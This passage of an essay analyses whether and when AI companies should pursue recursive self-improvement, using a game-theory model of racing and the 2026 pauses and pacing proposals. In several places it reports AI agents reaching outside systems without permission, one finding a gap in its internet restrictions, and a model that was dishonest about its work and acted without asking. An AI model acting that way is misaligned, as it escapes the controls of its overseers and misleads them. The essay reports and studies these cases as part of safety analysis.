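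Still, everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the run to go ahead. The evidence is also much weaker than the proofs in Omohundro's scaffolding scheme, and it mostly concerns whether the model will misbehave during training. A run could pass on all three counts and still produce a model that greatly speeds up the next round of research. Nobody seems to have a good test for whether that is acceptable.

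Conitzer saw how difficult it is to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. His working group had to do this in October 2026 at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. One member declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

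Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined today's AI with much greater skill at hacking and mathematics. Others imagined AI that runs factories and acts in the physical world for reasons people can follow. Still others imagined AI that thinks in concepts people can't grasp, so that even a well-meaning AI couldn't get useful answers from people about its plans. Better computer security would help with the first outcome but do little about the third. Conitzer would like people to understand which outcome to expect before anyone sets conditions. That is reasonable, but it doesn't give a company a date to plan around.

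### What competition does to a promise to wait

A company that waits for a sound design, or for a convincing safety case, may fall behind one that doesn't. According to the Los Angeles Times, Elon Musk said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in developing xAI's Grok models, and that full automation might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027. If a rival follows through on such plans, a company that waits gives up the benefits of recursive self-improvement without removing the danger.

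Conitzer uses a simple game to show when this reasoning holds. Two companies each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A company that starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes an expected damage of *r* to each company, so if both start, each suffers 2*r*. The table gives the result for one company.

| | The other starts | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Wait | −*r* | 0 |

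A company that starts instead of waiting is better off by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. If *r* is below 1, both therefore start, and each ends up with 1 − 2*r*. When *r* is between ½ and 1, this is less than the 0 each would get if both waited, so the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each acts in its own interest and both lose. With an *r* of ¾, for example, each ends up with −½. If *r* is below ½, both gain by starting. If *r* is above 1, a company harms itself by starting, so it has reason to wait even without an agreement.

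The result changes if a second process adds no risk. This would be so if such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. If the other company starts, the danger already exists, so a company gains 1 by starting too, however large *r* is. If the other waits, starting is worthwhile only if *r* is below 1. So with an *r* of 1½, each company prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if living there alone, but if one is already lighting candles, the other adds no risk by doing the same.

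He suspects the truth lies between the two versions. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the prisoner's dilemma covers values of *r* from ⅔ to 1, and the stag hunt covers values from 1 to 2.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by breaking an agreement even if it is certain that the other company will keep it, so the agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, a company wants to keep the agreement as long as it can see that the other is doing the same, so inspection may be enough. Anthropic has said that it would slow or pause its work if its global competitors did so too in a "verifiable manner". A company in a stag hunt would want this, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same and not follow through.

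Both players in Conitzer's game agree about *r*, but real companies don't. Suppose one company puts *r* at ¼ and the other at 1½, and the damage isn't additive. The optimistic company starts regardless, and the worried one, knowing this, starts too. A single optimist is enough to make everyone start, which is a serious problem for any scheme that relies on voluntary participation.

Drexler thought competition would do less harm than this suggests. He argued that companies and armies would hand quick tactical decisions to AI because acting faster gives them an advantage. In strategic decisions the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people have time to weigh an AI's advice, so there is little pressure to give up control. Starting a large training run is surely a strategic decision, but competition pushes laboratories to make it early, and people can do that without handing the decision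 to a machine.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate. It dropped the promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that worries about the risks more openly than most had dropped one of the clearest conditions any company had set in advance, because of competition.

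Several pauses followed later in the year, mostly because agents in training or testing had accessed outside computer systems without permission. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It had also stopped its models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each kind of work resume once staff judged it safe. Much of the work on Astra, its next model, was still paused at the time of the announcement. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold while researchers looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. The largest run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

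Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, it said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second stop, in September, was the broadest, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the stop had not kept new models off the market for long. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says the stop came at a "real competitive cost" and that it had to decide without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

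These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work, which sceptics had some reason to doubt. They are weaker evidence that it would stop because of a condition set beforehand. After an incident, staff know that something is wrong and can restart once they have fixed it. Under a condition set beforehand, they would have to stop while everything seems fine and the only reason for concern is a forecast. Fixing the last fault also may not prevent the next one. In August, OpenAI described network controls meant to keep any single breach from giving a model internet access. About a month later, an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

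In July, OpenAI let a limited number of its staff use a model trained for very long tasks, and saw failures that its existing tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that gradual deployment is valuable. A long design phase might not have found those failures, because they appeared only in use. But gradual deployment depends on the first failures being small enough to recover from.

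OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a stage that worked, because the company tested the model first and held it back when it failed. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, was not always honest about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. However, customers would not have liked a model that misled them, so OpenAI had both safety and business reasons to hold it back, and Altman treated the decision as ordinary. OpenAI also hopes to train further models from the same base, so the decision delayed a product but did not end that line of research.

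Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that the purpose was to strengthen security and alignment. Anthropic said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Of all the pauses in 2026, this one looks the most planned. But Anthropic chose the delay and can end it on its own, and a rival cannot confirm from outside that no pretraining is under way.

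### From pauses to an agreement

Many people inside the industry want something firmer. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, describes the July "Pacing the Frontier" letter as calling for preparations that would allow the world to slow the most advanced AI if necessary. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter. In September he wrote that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

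Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, then they would coordinate with one another on the pace of development, and finally governments would cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed only to the first step and that Altman promised to match it. That step is a sensible place to begin, since a company can take it without waiting for anyone, and nobody can verify an agreement about pace without some access to the companies' internal work. METR's assessment at Anthropic shows how much evaluators can learn from such access, although the redactions show that it has limits.

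Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September. In effect, he was relying on each company's interest in avoiding harm to itself. In the first version of Conitzer's game, that interest is enough to hold companies back if *r* is above 1, but not if *r* is between ½ and 1, because then each company gains by going ahead even though both end up worse off.

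Donald Trump was a bigger obstacle, since the second and third steps would be hard to enforce without the American government. According to Axios, he said in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that he had promised never to "stifle" AI. He did sign an accord with six technology companies that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary.

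The companies have since moved some way towards common rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI had already asked for compulsory rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which called on Congress to pass national safety requirements based on what models can do. On 30 November, Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

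The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable, somewhat like Cortese's scheme, in which an AI waits for people to catch up. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI says this has become harder as models have improved.

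This is staged self-improvement for a whole industry, and it needs a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. The measure is simple and covers a very general skill, but InfoCom reports that Pachocki acknowledges two weaknesses. The numbers are hard to compare between companies, and they miss gains from techniques such as reasoning step by step. The second weakness seems serious because reasoning models have driven much of the recent progress. A company could make its models far better at research with little change in their perplexity.

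OpenAI has published perplexity figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. In terms of Conitzer's game, the proposal describes the outcome that is better for everyone but doesn't yet give any player a reason to believe the others will choose it.

### What waiting costs

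Delay does harm even when every company delays. People who would have benefited from new medicines have to wait for them, and some will die before they arrive. Weston and Foerster add that some present harms occur because models are not capable enough. For example, someone may get round a model's safeguards with a trick that the model fails to detect.

Waiting may also slow down safety research. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach fully recursive self-improvement safely, but it values the goal because an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. On this view, a long pause delays the help people need to end the pause safely. Conitzer agrees that capable AI should assist, but thinks fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the system that will do the rest of the work is itself the last piece of alignment work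 that people do. If they get it wrong, nobody will be left to correct it, so they need to understand the problem quite well before they hand it over.

The usual reply to the argument from lost benefits is that a delay postpones them, whereas a catastrophe could end them for good. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for 100 years, and that the end date stays the same even if they start late. A one-year delay would then lose about 1% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. For Anthropic's six weeks, a reduction of a little over a tenth of a point would be enough. These figures are invented, and they count a benefit to someone in 80 years as much as one to a patient today. Anyone who gives more weight to people alive now will want a larger reduction in risk for each year of delay.

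The calculation also assumes that the delay makes the world safer. That depends on how people use the time and whether their competitors also wait. If a careful company stops for a year and a careless one takes the lead, the risk could rise. A company with a comfortable lead can stop for a while without being overtaken, which is presumably why Anthropic's revised policy treats a lead as a condition for pausing. A company without such a lead has to know what its rivals are doing, and for now it mostly has to trust what they say.
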